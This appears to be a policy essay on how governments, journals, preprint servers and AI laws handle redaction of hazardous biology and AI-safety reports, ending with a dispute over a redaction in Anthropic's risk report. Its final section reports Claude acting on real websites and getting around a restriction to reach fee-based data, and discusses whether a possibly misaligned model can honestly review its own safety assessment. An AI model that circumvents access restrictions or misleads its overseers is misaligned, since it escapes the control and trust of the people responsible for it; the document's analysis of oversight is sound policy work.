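The World Health Organization published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022. It covers research from planning to publication and asks governments, funders, institutions and publishers to share responsibility for the risks. It is useful to a country writing its own rules or a journal that has none, but it is not binding. The WHO cannot use it to inspect a laboratory or require anyone to justify a redaction.

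Britain also relies heavily on funders and guidance. Laboratories that hold listed pathogens have security duties under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, and major research funders ask applicants to consider how someone could misuse their work. The government's 2024 guidance on screening DNA orders is voluntary. As in the United States, the legal duties apply mainly to materials, so a privately funded design that exists only on a computer gets much less scrutiny.

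The European Union's main legal tool is its 2021 regulation on exports of dual-use goods, which covers some technical information as well as equipment. It exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. The H5N1 dispute raised the question of how far those exemptions go. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the question open.

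Export law is a clumsy way to control publication, because officials have to decide whether a paper may cross a border, and posting a paper online sends it across every border at once. It can also hinder managed access, as US export controls did with the H5N1 papers. But unlike the US funding policy, export law can apply to a private company.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is broader. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk and requires approval or registration for the upper two levels, whether or not the research has a government grant. But the levels apply to research and development activities, so it is unclear how officials would classify a design that nobody has made. The voluntary Tianjin guidelines, which Chinese and American scientists helped write in 2021, deal more directly with publication. Scientists who follow them are expected to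 weigh the benefits of spreading their results against the possible harm.

### Journals, preprint servers and conferences

Because there is so little law on publication, authors and editors usually decide what to publish. In February 2003, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, published a joint statement on security. They accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case the authors should change it or the journal should reject it. They also insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. It is hard for a redacted paper to meet both standards, as the missing botulinum sequence showed.

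The statement left each journal to arrange its own review. In 2011, David Resnik and colleagues published a survey of biomedical journals, which found that few had a written policy on dual-use research. Large journals can call in security specialists, and *Science* went through a long negotiation over the Paraphrase Project. A small journal that receives one worrying paper in ten years may have nobody to ask. Editors also see only what authors submit, so an agent's transcript in a separate repository could go unreviewed.

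Journals have less power than they did in 2003 because papers now often appear online first. Pappas describes an AI model that designed working bacteriophages that infect only *E. coli*. The team had chosen a model with no training on viruses that infect plants or animals, a largely voluntary precaution. They posted the paper as a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. By then, other people had already adapted the openly available model for new tasks. A redaction requested by an editor in the summer of 2026 would have been too late, because the preprint had been online for almost a year.

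The main check therefore has to happen at the preprint server, where it is much lighter. The biology server bioRxiv screens submissions for material that might endanger health or biosecurity, as well as for plagiarism and non-scientific work. Papers appear within days, which is much of the server's appeal, so a screener has little time to check whether a method is already public or how much a hidden detail in a supplement would help someone.

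Software can screen more papers than any panel of specialists could read closely. A 2026 study screened about 52,000 bioRxiv preprints for dual-use content. But dangerous papers are rare, so even an accurate program can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of the 52,000 contained something dangerous, and a program caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. It would flag about 1,130 preprints, and only 90 of those, or 8%, would contain anything dangerous. Specialists could work through 1,130 papers, so the program would still be useful for choosing what to read. A server that automatically blocked everything it flagged would hold up more than ten harmless papers for each dangerous one.

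Those figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to determine because experts disagree about what counts as dangerous. A program's labels can be no more reliable than the human judgements used to check them. Publishing the list of flagged papers would also create an attention hazard, because it would make the most worrying preprints easy to find in one place.

Papers about biological AI tools often go to large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, whose reviewers may know little about pathogens. NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist that covers safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse, and its reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. ICML requires a statement on the work's possible effects on society. These requirements at least make authors think about misuse before they submit. But conferences don't decide whether authors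 may post a model, and many authors have already posted both the model and the paper.

An AI company can avoid all these gatekeepers by publishing on its own website, as Anthropic did when it first announced ART. Nobody outside the company then has to approve the text or look at what it left out. The company may still consult specialists beforehand, and it has strong reasons to avoid a scandal. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the wider arrangement between AI companies and US officials as a system of voluntary consultations.

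### Redaction in AI law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the clearest legal terms on redaction. It applies to developers of the most computationally demanding AI models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

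Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

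These duties would partly help readers tell whether information was withheld for safety or for commercial secrecy. The developer would have to give readers some idea of what kind of information was missing and why, so a note such as "[Appendix redacted]" would not be enough by itself. The law also allows redactions for reasons other than hazard. Anthropic left proprietary information, material useful to attackers and unfinished analyses out of its ASL-3 report. In a document the law covers, the first two would easily qualify, but the unfinished analyses would need some other justification.

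The law's weak point is that it requires the developer to keep the full text for five years but does not assign anyone to read it routinely. California's attorney general can go to court over a violation, but would need some reason to suspect one, and a well-written justification for a bad redaction looks much like one for a good redaction. The five-year rule still makes a later investigation possible, because it stops a company from destroying the evidence.

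The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access from the start to their safety frameworks and their reports on each model. The public may get only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

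Readers in the EU may therefore see less than readers in California, but an EU official can compare the summary with the original. The AI Office would need staff who understand biology to make much use of that comparison. It would also have to protect a collection of documents that attackers would want.

Neither set of terms covers an ordinary biology paper. If an AI company redacted a sequence from a preprint, SB 53 would not require an explanation, because the law does not require the company to publish the preprint. The AI Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, and their output. The table compares who would normally read the withheld part under each arrangement.

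| Arrangement | Who has to follow it | Does it cover redactions in a private AI lab's biology paper? | Who reads the withheld part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | Scientists and institutions with federal life-science funds | Generally no | Nobody by default, though reviewers may see sensitive details of a project |
| Journal review | Authors who submit a paper | Yes, if the lab submits it | Editors and any specialists they consult, if the authors share it |
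| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | No, only redactions in safety documents | Nobody routinely, but the developer must keep it for five years |
| EU code of practice | AI companies that sign it | No, only removals from safety documents | The AI Office |

### An incident that Claude wanted published

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the chance that the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, offers a rare view of a dispute over a redaction. It has a section on the scope and transparency of its redactions, and it includes Claude's review of the chapter on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against what its developers intend. The disputed passage was about misalignment, not biology, but the same company would decide what to cut from a report on a dangerous protein.

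The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it to look for anything the draft got wrong, left out or redacted too heavily. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by acknowledging that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the chapter candid and largely faithful to the record.

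Claude also criticised one part of the chapter as more reassuring than the evidence justified, and said that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

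Anthropic published the objection and kept the redaction. According to The Next Web, it called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. In that reply, Anthropic did not explain why even a short, general description of the incident would have been unsafe. It may have had a good reason. The incident might involve another organisation's confidential information or an unfixed weakness, and the details that made it informative might be the ones that made it sensitive.

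The company has since described some incidents in reduced form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because the organisations asked it to. It told readers about these omissions and the reasons for them, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Readers can still learn what Claude did, such as getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. This supports Claude's argument that partial publication is often possible, but does not show that it was possible for the August incident.

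The rest of the report gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic was simply hiding something embarrassing. The company disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for 11 months. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges on those platforms. Staff reviewed the conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged outside deliberate safety testing and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had not considered those platforms as a source of risk.

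That correction also shows a limit of checking redactions. The company had not thought to look there when it wrote the February report, so the omission was not a redaction, and someone who read every blacked-out word would have missed it. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers the August report moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". To test that presumption, a reviewer needs the company's internal records as well as the unredacted report.

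The best argument for using Claude is that it had those records. A model can search years of messages and code much faster than a person, without taking a copy outside the company. Claude also criticised its maker in public, which a reviewer designed only to reassure readers would be less likely to do.

But Claude is a poor judge of this chapter. The question was whether Claude models might be misaligned, and a misaligned model could give a misleading answer, so trusting the review means assuming much of what the chapter is meant to prove. Anthropic also trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish its answer. Even an honest review might reflect the blind spots of the people who shaped the model and the gaps in its training data. And a company gains some credibility from publishing mild criticism of itself, even if it changes nothing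 in response.

Outside reviewers may lack access to the evidence they need to check a company's claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge its reasoning independently but could not compare it with the messages and documents that Claude had searched. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a company that can block a review can prevent readers from learning that a reviewer objected. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

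Earlier reports set a better precedent on redactions. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also planned to let some outside reviewers see and comment on the redacted text in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. When reviewing another report, METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions, which helps when the written record is unclear. A company can therefore give an outsider sensitive material without making it public, though Anthropic chose to offer the access each time.

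An outside reviewer of a biology redaction would need to see the full text, the records behind it and the reason for each cut. For each redaction, the reviewer could publish a short verdict on whether the stated reason is genuine and whether a less specific version would be safe. The reviewer should also tell readers if the missing part changes the conclusion, even if the reviewer cannot explain how. The company could check the verdict for hazardous details, but someone else should settle any dispute over them, since otherwise the company could again veto what is published.

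Each additional person who checks a redaction could leak the material, and very few people understand both dangerous biology and AI systems well enough to judge it. A cautious reviewer may approve every cut, because nobody will blame them for a detail that stayed secret. A reviewer who depends on the company for future work also has a reason to agree with its decisions.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help select the company's directors, could make the choice, since it can already request an external review of a risk report. The Next Web and thezvi both point out that it had not done so for the August report. The trustees could begin with the one incident that Claude thought the public should know about, and ask an outside reader whether a shorter account would be safe to publish.
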